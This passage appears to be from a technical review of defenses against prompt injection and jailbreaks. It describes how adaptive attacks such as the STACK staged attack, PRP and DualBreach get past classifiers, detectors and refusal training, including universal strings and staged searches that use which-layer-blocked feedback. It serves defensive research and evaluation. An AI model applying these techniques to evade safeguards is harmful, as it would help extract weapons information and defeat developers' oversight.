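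### Why training on known attacks failed

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all change the model itself, using examples of attacks that their designers collected or generated in advance. Write $L(\theta, a)$ for how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does when it meets attack $a$. Training on a fixed set of attacks $A$ looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_{a \in A} L(\theta, a).$$

A model can score very well on this measure and still be weak against attacks outside $A$. The attacker chooses an attack after the weights are final and has no reason to choose one from the training set.

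Researchers met the same problem with image classifiers. The version of adversarial training that gave meaningful robustness there solves a harder problem,

$$\min_\theta \max_{a \in S} L(\theta, a),$$

where $S$ contains every attack the designers want to withstand. The search for the worst attack runs again as the weights change, so a weakness that opens up during training soon becomes a training example. With images, $S$ is usually the set of all pixel changes below some small limit, and following the gradient finds a nearly worst case quickly. The resulting robustness extends only to attacks in $S$.

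Neither condition carries over well to text. An attacker can write anything, so $S$ has no natural boundary, and finding even one good attack may take hundreds of queries. *PIPETTE* (2026), which proposes a training defense for agents, describes attacks adapted to each target as good stress tests but too resource-intensive for producing the thousands of injections a training set needs. The paper instead trains an attacker once, against the undefended model, and collects the injections it writes.

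Attacks generated by a learning process can also share one trick. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that an attacker rewarded only for success will keep using the first rewording that works, so thousands of its examples may add little coverage. They gave the attacker they used for training an extra reward for strategies that its earlier attacks hadn't used.

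*Learning to Inject* (2026) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign reduced the success rate of template attacks to nearly 0% but did not stop attacks trained with reinforcement learning. The model still performed its ordinary tasks under attack, which suggests that the attacks exploited gaps in what it had learned to reject rather than simply confusing it.

Schwinn and Geisler had already broken Circuit Breakers in 2024 by optimizing the numerical representation of the input, which requires white-box access. The same year, Li, Han and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people could beat it and other defenses over several turns of conversation. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues added an automated attack that wrote ordinary text and succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried. But their score used the probabilities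 that the model assigned to particular words, which a chatbot's users normally can't see.

### Detectors and hidden tests

A stand-alone detector scans data before it reaches the model and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small text classifiers trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. After each attempt, the evolutionary search received the detector's confidence score and whether it had flagged the text.

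Many of the injections that got through read like routine office notes. A detector that sees such a note out of context can't block it without also blocking a lot of harmless text, and Protect AI and PIGuard were already blocking too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no defense, but only 39% with either of these detectors. Few developers would therefore accept the setting that gave PIGuard its relatively good result. PromptGuard left the model almost as useful as before, but adaptive attacks against it still succeeded 94% of the time.

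The other two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data. If the model fails to repeat the key, the data has probably overridden its instructions, and the system flags the data. The team tested whether an attacker could pass this check and also make the protected model do a different task, such as classifying spam when the user had asked about sentiment. The attacker passed the check every time, and the model did the substituted task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. Early in training, nearly every attack failed. Midway through, the attacker found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them.

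MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarize the same data. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the data must be causing them, and MELON flags an injection. Even without information about this design, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3, because some injections happened to take effect only in the first run. With that information, it quickly found injections designed to behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

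MELON slowed some of the human attackers. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defense and 0.4% with it. Other comparisons from the competition are harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place, but only 9.3% with no defense. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker that much, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each challenge and how much they had practiced.

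### What the results show about stacks

Nasr and colleagues write that adding detectors doesn't solve the problem and that their attacks worked "even when multiple guardrails are combined." The claim about combined guardrails goes further than their published experiments. They say they evaluated each defense in isolation, and their appendices include no test with two or more detectors at once.

The experiments include stacks of two layers. A detector and the model behind it form one such stack, since an attack has to evade the detector and still work on the model. The appendices also pair each outside defense with MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections. Comparing results on MetaSecAlign and Llama 3.3 70B shows what that training added to each outside defense.

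| Outside defense | Attack success, Llama 3.3 | Attack success, MetaSecAlign | Median queries, Llama 3.3 | Median queries, MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 99% | 14 | 37 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 100% | 99% | 17 | 37 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |
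| MELON | 95% | 84% | 13 | 77 |

The additional training made almost no difference to whether the search succeeded, except perhaps with MELON, but it made the search two to six times longer. The medians count only scenarios in which the search found an attack, so they understate the number of queries needed against defenses where it often failed, such as PIGuard. Even 93 queries is a small number for an automated attacker, but a second layer that multiplies the number of queries could matter if the first layer were much stronger.

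These figures don't show whether the layers fail independently. If one layer misses 96% of attacks and another misses 94%, both will miss about 90% even if they fail independently. Adding an independent layer helps much only when the individual miss rates are low, and under adaptive attack they were high. For MetaSecAlign with PIGuard, the attack success rate would be about 59% if the layers failed independently, and the search achieved 64%. With 80 scenarios, that difference is well within the noise.

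The search also received the detector's verdict and confidence separately from the model's response, which helps an attacker. The experiments don't measure how much longer the search would take if the whole system returned a single uninformative refusal. The human competitors broke the same kinds of defense with less feedback, since they saw the agent's behavior but weren't told that a detector might be present.

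A stronger underlying model helped more than most of the outside defenses. Against GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded and the search succeeded 75% of the time. Adding Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate to 47%, PIGuard to 49% and Model Armor to 56%, but the rate was 81% with Protect AI. The team expects more parallel attempts to break these combinations too, but didn't test this. None of its experiments involved the longer stacks of defenses that OpenAI and Anthropic place around their leading models.

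### People against automated search

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the competition and the automated tests. Participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69% with 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers can't yet rely on automation to find every weakness.

The comparison favors the humans because hundreds of people could try each scenario from different starting points, and a single success counted for all of them. The automated search ran only once per scenario, with no restarts, even though its results varied a lot from run to run. A fairer comparison is with the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A single skilled person and a single automated run were therefore about equally effective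 in 2025, and the participants as a group did better than either.

### Objections and the authors' reply

One objection is that the attackers had far more computing power than most real attackers would. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and say it was deliberate, because they wanted to know whether each defense works at all. Security researchers traditionally assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample resources. They argue that if a cluster of processors can break a defense in a day, the amount of computation required offers no real protection.

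This reply leaves out a provider's ability to close accounts while an attacker is still searching. But the searches were short, with the median successful attack taking between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. Someone planting injections may also be able to practice on their own copy of an agent, where blocked attempts alert nobody. The objection applies more strongly to the reinforcement learning attacks, which took at least 160 attempts per example and often used probabilities from inside the target.

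The objection is stronger for detector scores, because many deployed systems don't return them. A defender could gain some time by hiding the scores. The authors again answer that a defense shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret, and the results from human attackers give this some support.

The success rates also aren't comparable across defenses. The team followed each original evaluation, so the benchmarks, models and definitions of success differ, and it states that it isn't ranking the defenses. The 100% against StruQ and the 71% against PIGuard, for example, come from different tasks. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe the same problem across the field in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies. Xu and colleagues add that an attack with a high success rate may not reproduce consistently. These differences make it meaningless to rank the defenses by these rates, but they can't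 explain why the success rate against one defense rises from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark.

### Tests and stronger defenses since then

He, Wang and colleagues repeated part of the study in 2026 with seven of the same defenses on two small open models. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the success rate of the best attack against each defense averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher with adaptive attacks. They measured the adaptive rates on 40 especially vulnerable cases and the static rates on 420, so part of the increase may come from the choice of cases. Adaptive attacks again succeeded more often than static ones, but their success rates were much lower than in the earlier study.

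The RETA defense trains the model to reason before each action about whether that action follows from what the user asked. The user's request stays the same however an attacker rewords an injection. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested. RETA addresses a real weakness in earlier defenses, but these results come from its own designers. The low attack success rates that *The Attacker Moves Second* overturned also came from the designers of the defenses being tested, so RETA still needs testing by other people who are trying to break it.

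OpenAI has moved closer to the kind of training that worked for images. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, trains against a group of defending models that are learning at the same time, so its attacks change as the defenders improve. The Hacker News (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, trained with these attacks, failed a direct prompt injection benchmark one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 had four months earlier. But the technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports less training so far on multi-turn conversations and on jailbreaks for forbidden content.

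Other researchers now train a new attacker against each defended model, as in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026). *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) still followed the older practice, scoring four defenses on 20 fixed prompts per model. A simple safety reminder cut attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B, according to a judge with known defects. The prompting defenses had the same sort of evidence before anyone adapted an attack to them.

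Defenses that don't depend on a model's judgment may hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models under nine defense setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is a narrow case, though, because the defender knew exactly which secrets to look for, whereas dangerous advice has no fixed wording that a program could match.

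Another approach fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted data, so that planted text can't redirect it. Nasr and colleagues left out such defenses, including CaMeL, because their attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for attacking these defenses with full knowledge of their rules. Its description of the protocol lists the outcome of a strong optimized attack as unknown.

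Google DeepMind later tested leading models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned off the safeguards outside the Gemini models and had groups of AI agents search for injections. The injections asked only for harmless, irrelevant actions, so the models couldn't resist them just by recognizing harmful requests. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of 100 scenarios through the first 150 queries, but in only 66% through the full 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10%, and three leading open-weight models resisted in 1% each.

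Argon's robustness depended on the strength of the attacker and on whether the attacker could read its reasoning. With its reasoning hidden, Argon withstood up to 150 queries in more than 96% of scenarios against every weaker attacker, but in only 87% when Argon itself was the attacker. The rate was 92% when Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Argon's reasoning as it attacked. Testing only with weaker attackers and hidden reasoning would have made Argon look more robust than it was.

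Kurakin and colleagues also describe human attacks as nearly saturated, since recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time on attacks from a public competition. But those attacks were written against other models and then reused. The low rate shows that old human attacks rarely work on these models, but it doesn't show whether people could find new ones.

In a smaller test, the Google team used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, the same number as *The Attacker Moves Second*, to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's safeguards outside the model turned on. The attacks succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 queries. In 2025, the paper's search attack had succeeded in every scenario against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, in half of them within about 13 queries. The two tests used different attackers, and the newer system had both a newer model and outside safeguards, so the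 comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from combining the two.

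## Attacking a defense stack one layer at a time

The attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* targeted one outside defense at a time. McKenzie and colleagues released STACK, short for "staged attack", in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It targets an input classifier, a model trained to refuse and an output classifier together. It finds a way past each layer separately, then combines these methods in one message.

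### The target and the questions

McKenzie and colleagues built their target from freely available models. They protected Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, and turned off its reasoning mode. They required every classifier to be smaller than the model it guarded, because checks in a real product have to be cheap and fast. Each stack they compared used a single classifier model to judge both the messages and the answers.

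They tried six models for that job. Four were specialized safety classifiers: WildGuard, ShieldGemma and two versions of Llama Guard. The other two, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, were ordinary chat models that became classifiers through a prompt. The prompt gave two worked examples (hence "few-shot-prompted") and asked for a yes or no on whether the text would help someone cause harm, whatever excuse came with it. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the raw values the model assigns to the two words, the harm score is

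$$f = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

The team set thresholds for the 15% refusal rate by running 4,000 harmless queries through each stack and dividing the refusals as evenly as possible between the two classifiers. The Gemma 2 stack then blocked any message that scored 0.047 or more and any answer that scored 0.011 or more, so it blocked text even when a classifier rated it very probably harmless.

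The team first attacked each stack with three static methods. The strongest overall was PAP, in which a language model rewrites a request using persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. PAP had 40 tries at each request. The table gives its success rates on two sets of harmful questions.

| Classifier | PAP on StrongREJECT | PAP on ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% |
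| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% |
| Qwen3, prompted | 33% | 1% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% |
| Gemma 2, prompted | 12% | 0% |

The prompted Gemma 2 did best. This surprised the team because Google had fine-tuned ShieldGemma from the same base model to detect harmful text. The other two static attacks also failed completely against the Gemma 2 stack on ClearHarm.

*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, limited to those that almost anyone would agree are harmful. Older sets such as StrongREJECT contain many dual-use questions, which have a legitimate version with a similar answer, so an attack that rewrites them can look more effective than it is. *ClearHarm* gives the example of a StrongREJECT request that becomes an ordinary programming question when one word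 is deleted. The model's answer is still useful to the attacker, but no classifier could block it without also blocking ordinary programmers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe ClearHarm as harder for attackers than the older sets. The table supports this only for the three best classifiers. With weaker classifiers or none, PAP succeeded more often on ClearHarm. Plainly harmful questions are easier for a good classifier to recognize, so ClearHarm better separates good classifiers from poor ones. Using ClearHarm also makes the 0% against Gemma 2 a fair starting point for an adaptive attack, because the classifiers weren't failing on borderline cases.

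### How the pieces fit together

A STACK message has three main parts:

- $q_m$, the request, rewritten so that the model will answer it;
- $j_q$, a string that leads the input classifier to accept the message;
- $j_r$, a string that leads the output classifier to accept the answer.

The output classifier does not receive the user's message, so the message also instructs the model to copy $j_r$ into its answer, which the classifier does receive. The two strings are universal, meaning the same pair is used for every request and only $q_m$ changes.

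The attack begins with the model. McKenzie and colleagues used PAP to produce $q_m$. PAP needs no feedback from its target, so they could do this before they had a way past the input classifier.

The team next searches for $j_q$. The input classifier only accepts or rejects each message, so the team's search algorithm, Confirm, scores each candidate string by how many of 16 different requests it gets through. Confirm keeps the highest-scoring candidates, adds, deletes or swaps tokens in them, and tests again. During this search, the message contains random text where $j_r$ will go, so that inserting the real string later changes the classifier's input as little as possible.

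The search for $j_r$ works the same way, but each trial is slower because the message has to pass the input classifier and the model has to write an answer containing the candidate string before the output classifier evaluates anything. If the input classifier flags a candidate, Confirm counts that as a failure too.

The search for $j_q$ has to come before the search for $j_r$, because no candidate for $j_r$ reaches the output classifier until $j_q$ gets past the input classifier. The attacker also has to know which layer blocked a message, because the output classifier will stop most of the harmful answers during the search for $j_q$. STACK is therefore a guided search of the kind described earlier.

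### Results, cost and interference

Against the Gemma 2 stack, STACK succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm questions, while PAP alone succeeded on none. For one sample request, the rewritten message scored 0.9998 on the input classifier without $j_q$ and 0.014 with the attack strings. The answer's score fell from 0.996 to 0.002. McKenzie and colleagues had searched for the strings using StrongREJECT requests, so the strings also worked on questions not used in the search.

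The 71% figure is again based on up to 40 rewrites of each request. If all requests were equally difficult and the rewrites independent, a 3% success rate per attempt would produce about this figure, since $1 - 0.97^{40} \approx 0.70$. Requests differ in difficulty, so the true average is probably higher, but an attacker should still expect many failures for each useful answer.

The team ran four combinations of strings from start to finish, and the best one succeeded 71% of the time. The others did worse, even though each string had done well in its own search. When the team replaced Qwen3-14B with other open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, the attack still succeeded more than 30% of the time in the worst case.

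The searches used 507 hours on Nvidia H100 data center chips and cost about $1,000. The search for $j_r$ took 436 of those hours, because the model had to write an answer for every trial. The total excludes the considerable computing used to find good settings.

Much of that computing went into running the target. Someone attacking a commercial service would leave that expense to the provider but would have to send a very large number of messages. At the published settings, one search for $j_q$ involves 1,024 rounds of 16 candidates, each tried on 16 requests, or about 260,000 messages. The team ran 20 such searches. The target had no account monitoring, whereas a provider that looks for repeated attempts would have many chances to notice them. The $1,000 is therefore a good estimate of what the attack costs on a private copy of a stack, but not on a service that can close accounts.

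STACK also succeeded less often than PAP had against the undefended model, where PAP's success rate was 99%. The classifiers therefore kept some value even after the attacker had found strings to beat them, but they blocked few of the attacks that still failed. When McKenzie and colleagues sent the STACK messages to Qwen3-14B without the classifiers, the success rate for the best pair of strings was only slightly higher.

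Most of the loss occurred because the strings and the instruction to copy one of them distracted the model from the request. Its answers became less helpful or partly off the subject, and under the study's strict grading these counted as failures. In effect, the classifiers protected the model by forcing the attacker to add this distracting text.

This kind of protection may not last, because each search targeted its own layer and mostly didn't account for the damage it did elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a later version could penalize strings that make the model's answers worse, though they didn't build one. A more capable model might also follow the copying instruction with less damage to its answer, which would help the attacker.

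### Transfer to a stack that gives no feedback

McKenzie and colleagues also built a transfer version of STACK, for an attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. Its substitute classifiers were Qwen3 models with a short prompt and no worked examples. Because the attacker controls the substitutes, Confirm could use their actual scores instead of counting acceptances, and the searches took only 15 H100 hours, or about $30.

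This transfer attack succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm questions against the Gemma 2 stack. Different companies had trained the two classifier models, and their prompts differed in length and detail, but some strings that fooled one also fooled the other. Using classifiers from different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that they have separate weaknesses. Both classifiers were general chat models answering a yes-or-no question about harm, so the experiment doesn't show how well such strings would transfer to another kind of classifier, such as a linear probe.

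The 33% also can't be used to estimate how often the classifiers fail together, because it comes from the best strings, which the team chose by testing them on the individual components of the target. An attacker who sees only the final result couldn't do that. McKenzie and colleagues say they took this shortcut to save time, and that the attacker could instead test pairs of strings on the full stack. They compare this task to a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for each play.

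Ten searches for each classifier would give at most 100 pairs to test, and ten messages for each pair would make 1,000 in total. The black-box search needs far more than that, but McKenzie and colleagues count only 40 rewrites per request when they argue that monitoring is less likely to catch the transfer attack. The 33% result shows that usable strings existed and that a substitute could supply them, but it does not measure how often an attacker without component access would have found the right pair.

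The transfer attack also has a weakness that the 71% attack lacks. Its output string worked only at the end of an answer, and the team couldn't find one that transferred well at the beginning. The position didn't matter in the test because the stack's output classifier read each answer whole. A streaming classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, would have reached the harmful text first and could have stopped the answer before the string appeared. The 71% attack puts its string at the start, but McKenzie and colleagues didn't test either attack against a streaming classifier.

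### Two other ways to beat a classifier and a model

The idea of making a model copy an attack string into its answer is older than STACK. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024), in *PRP*, used it against models protected by a guard, a second language model that reads only the answers. Write $G(r) = 0$ when the guard accepts an answer $r$. The attacker wants a string $\Delta$ that makes the guard accept anything that follows it, and an opening text $p$ that makes the model $m$ begin any answer with $\Delta$. In symbols, with a dot for joining texts,

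$$G(\Delta \cdot r) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad m(p \cdot q) = \Delta \cdot m(q)$$

for every answer $r$ and message $q$. Putting the second condition into the first gives $G(m(p \cdot q)) = G(\Delta \cdot m(q)) = 0$, so any jailbreak that worked without the guard will work with it.

Real strings satisfy these conditions only approximately. To get $\Delta$ into the answer, Mangaokar and colleagues used an opening text of up to ten harmless questions and answers, with $\Delta$ at the start of each answer, and relied on the model to continue the pattern. Longer strings were better at fooling the guard but harder for the model to copy exactly, and the best compromise was 15 to 20 tokens.

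With GPT-3.5 guarding Llama 2 70B, PAP alone never succeeded. Adding PRP raised the success rate to 80%, although the attackers had no access to the guard and had built the string on four smaller models. This is earlier evidence that such strings transfer between classifiers, again with chat models acting as guards.

PRP succeeded more often against the guarded model than PAP did without a guard (66%). Mangaokar and colleagues suggest that the example exchanges made the model more willing to answer. STACK's strings had the opposite effect, but the two studies measured success differently. PRP's evaluation counted any returned answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it was off topic, so some interference could have gone unnoticed.

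McKenzie and colleagues argue that an input classifier, the obvious countermeasure, could easily block PRP's suspicious-looking messages. Huang, Xiu and colleagues (2025) report a test of this in *DualBreach*. With Llama Guard 3 checking the input, PRP succeeded on none of the requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two common sets of harmful questions. Huang and colleagues explain that PRP puts the same text in front of every request, which gives the classifier an easy pattern to detect.

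Their data suggest that this is only part of the reason. Llama Guard 3 accepted just 3% of the plain HarmBench requests, which had no attack text, so it was probably reacting to the harmful request as much as to PRP's addition. When the researchers disguised the requests first, 89% got through, and 70% still did with PRP added. On AdvBench, however, adding PRP to disguised requests cut the share that got through from 97% to 10%. An input classifier makes PRP harder to use, but disguising the request well can restore some of PRP's effectiveness.

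DualBreach, the attack that Huang and colleagues designed, works on the model and the classifier together. It starts from the harmful answer the attacker wants and asks a language model to infer an innocent-looking request that might lead to it. It then adjusts that request to reduce a combined loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{guard}} + \lambda_2 \left( \mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} \right).$$

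The first term is low when the classifier rates the message safe. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}$ is low when the model is likely to start complying, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$ is low when it's likely to refuse, so subtracting it pushes the message away from refusals. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each goal counts. In every round, DualBreach takes one step against the classifier and another against the model. It therefore accounts for interference from the start, while with STACK it mostly shows up at the end.

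The drawback of DualBreach is that it needs gradients, so the attacker must be able to read a model's internal values. Huang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as a stand-in for the target model and, for classifiers whose internals they couldn't access, trained a proxy to imitate the classifiers' decisions. Confirm can work directly from a yes-or-no answer.

When Llama Guard 3 checked both the messages sent to GPT-4 and its answers, DualBreach succeeded on 90% of AdvBench requests, compared with 67% for PAP and 0% for PRP. When the classifier checked only the messages, DualBreach succeeded on 91% and PAP on 80%. Adding the check on answers therefore lowered PAP's success rate by 13 percentage points, but lowered that of DualBreach, which was built to attack both layers, by only 1 point.

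Most of this success seems to come from the opening rewrite, which disguises the request, so the result supports joint optimization less strongly than it appears to. When each attack got a single attempt against GPT-4 with the input check, the rewrite alone succeeded on 54% of AdvBench requests and the full method on 60%. On HarmBench, the rewrite alone did slightly better, by 47% to 46%. Optimization therefore added little in these tests, though it may help more when the attacker has several attempts.

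The 90% also doesn't mean that DualBreach is stronger than STACK. Llama Guard 3 was a weak defense, and McKenzie and colleagues had found that PAP beat it on 77% of ClearHarm questions. DualBreach's grading was also looser. An answer with no refusal phrase needed to score only 0.4 out of 1 for how well it matched the harmful request, while STACK's answers needed full marks. Neither study tried DualBreach on the Gemma 2 stack, which would have been a much harder test.

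### The same approach against Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

The test stack was much weaker than a commercial one. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) note in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a summary of the paper's first version, that they used smaller models and none of the extensive synthetic training data behind Anthropic's classifiers. They also tested only English questions about weapons. The 2026 revision partly addresses these limitations with attacks on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025.

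McKenzie and colleagues still treated each layer as a separate problem, but changed most of the methods. PAP didn't work on Opus 4, for example. They found a different weakness in each layer, largely by hand, and combined them. The resulting universal jailbreak obtained harmful answers to 79% of 100 questions about biological weapons, with the model's reasoning mode off. When they let a language model rephrase the questions, the jailbreak worked on all 100.

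Automated search had a smaller role than in the laboratory. Against Opus 4's input classifier, Confirm failed when it started from scratch, because the classifier blocked every candidate and the count stayed at zero. It helped only after the researchers had found a trick that worked some of the time, which it then made reliable. A strong classifier can therefore stop this kind of search without hiding anything, as long as it blocks the first few attempts and no person finds a partial bypass.

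The experiments also generated so many harmful messages that Anthropic would have banned the account if it had not approved the work in advance. An outside attacker would have needed many accounts or a method that was harder to detect.

On GPT-5, the researchers got past the input classifier and the model's refusals, even at the highest reasoning setting. A slower check flagged the conversation only after the model had given a full answer, and the system then blocked later harmful answers more readily. An attacker's gains depended on starting new conversations that OpenAI wouldn't connect with the old ones. The researchers found a way to do this through weaknesses in user identity checks.

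Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted that the answers were harmful, and fixed some of the weaknesses after the researchers reported them. The success rates are from before those fixes. They are still good evidence that staged attacks can work on more than small models with improvised classifiers, but they don't show that the automated STACK procedure could have beaten either system.

### Hiding which layer blocked a request

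McKenzie and colleagues mainly recommend making all refusals look the same, which would remove the signal that the staged search relies on. They propose having the model write every refusal. When a classifier blocks a request, the system would prompt the model to refuse in its own words.

To keep response times from revealing which layer blocked a message, the system can run every message through all the layers, even after one has blocked it. The developer then pays to generate answers that nobody will see.

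Streaming makes it harder to hide which layer blocked a request. If an answer stops halfway through, the attacker knows that the message passed the input classifier and that the model agreed to help, regardless of how the refusal that follows is worded. A developer could avoid this by holding back each answer until the output classifier has read all of it, but users would have to wait.

McKenzie and colleagues didn't run STACK against a stack with uniform refusals, so we don't know how much uniform refusals would help. The gap between 71% and 33% doesn't measure this, because the transfer attack used different searches and had help from component tests. But Confirm failed against Opus 4 when every message was blocked, which suggests that removing the signal can defeat this kind of search.

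Hiding which layer blocked a request does little to stop adversarial strings that an attacker has developed against a substitute classifier. To defend against these strings, McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers keep their classifiers unlike any model the public can obtain. Developers can fine-tune on private data or start from a private base model, and they can avoid releasing closely related models or selling access to the classifier as a moderation service.

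DualBreach's results give this advice some support. Huang and colleagues needed only 1,100 example texts to train a proxy for OpenAI's moderation service. They needed 1,600 for Google's, and that proxy was much less accurate. Its acceptance rate for plain harmful requests differed from the real service's by up to 31 percentage points. Messages they optimized against Llama Guard 3 also transferred unevenly to other guardrails. On AdvBench, 92% of the optimized messages got past the tool Guardrails AI, compared with 2% of plain requests. Against Google's service, the figures were 45% and 30%, and on the other two question sets the optimized messages did slightly worse than the plain ones. But Google's service already let through nearly half of the plain requests in those sets, so its resistance to transfer didn't make it a good classifier.

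Keeping a classifier private denies the attacker a close copy to practice on, but an attack can work without one. In the STACK experiment, strings developed on a substitute that wasn't a close copy of Gemma 2 still worked on a third of the questions.

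## The 2025 bug bounties against Constitutional Classifiers

McKenzie and colleagues built their test stack without the synthetic training data that Anthropic uses for its own classifiers. On 3 February 2025, Anthropic explained how it makes that data and invited the public to attack a chatbot guarded by the new classifiers. The public found a universal jailbreak in a week. A smaller, invited group had earlier spent two months attacking a stricter prototype without finding one.

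### From written rules to classifiers

Training starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of subjects the classifiers should block or allow. Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but forbidding recipes for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues generated the training examples with a version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse. It wrote questions on every subject in the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any refusals. The team made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. They could cover a new threat by editing the list and generating a new training set.

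Adding examples generated from the permitted subjects improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because the team sets thresholds by how many harmless messages the classifiers block. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry has to run at a laxer threshold, where it also misses more attacks.

The input classifier reads the message inside a template that explains the task, and gives its verdict by predicting the next word. The output classifier produces a number after every token instead. This was slightly less accurate in the team's tests but easier to use on an answer that is still being written. Let $z_t$ be its raw score after $t$ tokens, and let $\sigma$ be the function that turns a raw score into a probability. During training, its estimate that the finished answer will be harmful is

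$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau),$$

and the training compares this estimate with the correct label at every token. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, so every token contributes its own learning signal. It then rises steadily, reaching 1 three-quarters of the way through training. From then on the estimate can only stay level or go up as the answer continues. Using the maximum from the start could have made training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would have contributed a signal.

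A classifier of this kind could still stop an answer after the dangerous part has reached the user. To check, the team collected about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. If the output classifier had caught an answer, they cut it off at the token where the classifier would have stopped the stream. A language model compared the shortened answers with an unguarded model's answers and judged only 117 of the shortened ones still harmful.

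### The automated test

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers to block chemical weapons information and generated thousands of jailbreak attempts to get answers to ten questions on that subject. They kept only attempts that worked on a model without refusal training. They also held out 5,681 that used techniques missing from the training data, including some designed to get past classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of the held-out attempts alone and more than 95% with the classifiers. Anthropic announced the result as a drop in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%.

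The team counted an answer as a success if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including at least two harmful ones, so the 4.4% includes some fairly thin answers. No single technique worked on all ten questions, but at 4.4%, someone drawing attempts at random would need about 23 tries on average to get one success. The test was also static, since nobody revised the attempts after seeing what these classifiers blocked.

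The classifiers were small fine-tuned models based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they did better than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with 32 examples. McKenzie and colleagues, however, had found that among freely available models, a prompted chat model beat a specialized classifier built on the same base. Fine-tuning evidently isn't enough by itself, and the training data is a likely reason for the difference.

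The protection added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 conversations and isn't statistically significant. Chemists would notice a larger effect, because the classifiers blocked 3.4% of a set of ordinary chemistry conversations, on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused, and wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions.

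### Two months against a prototype

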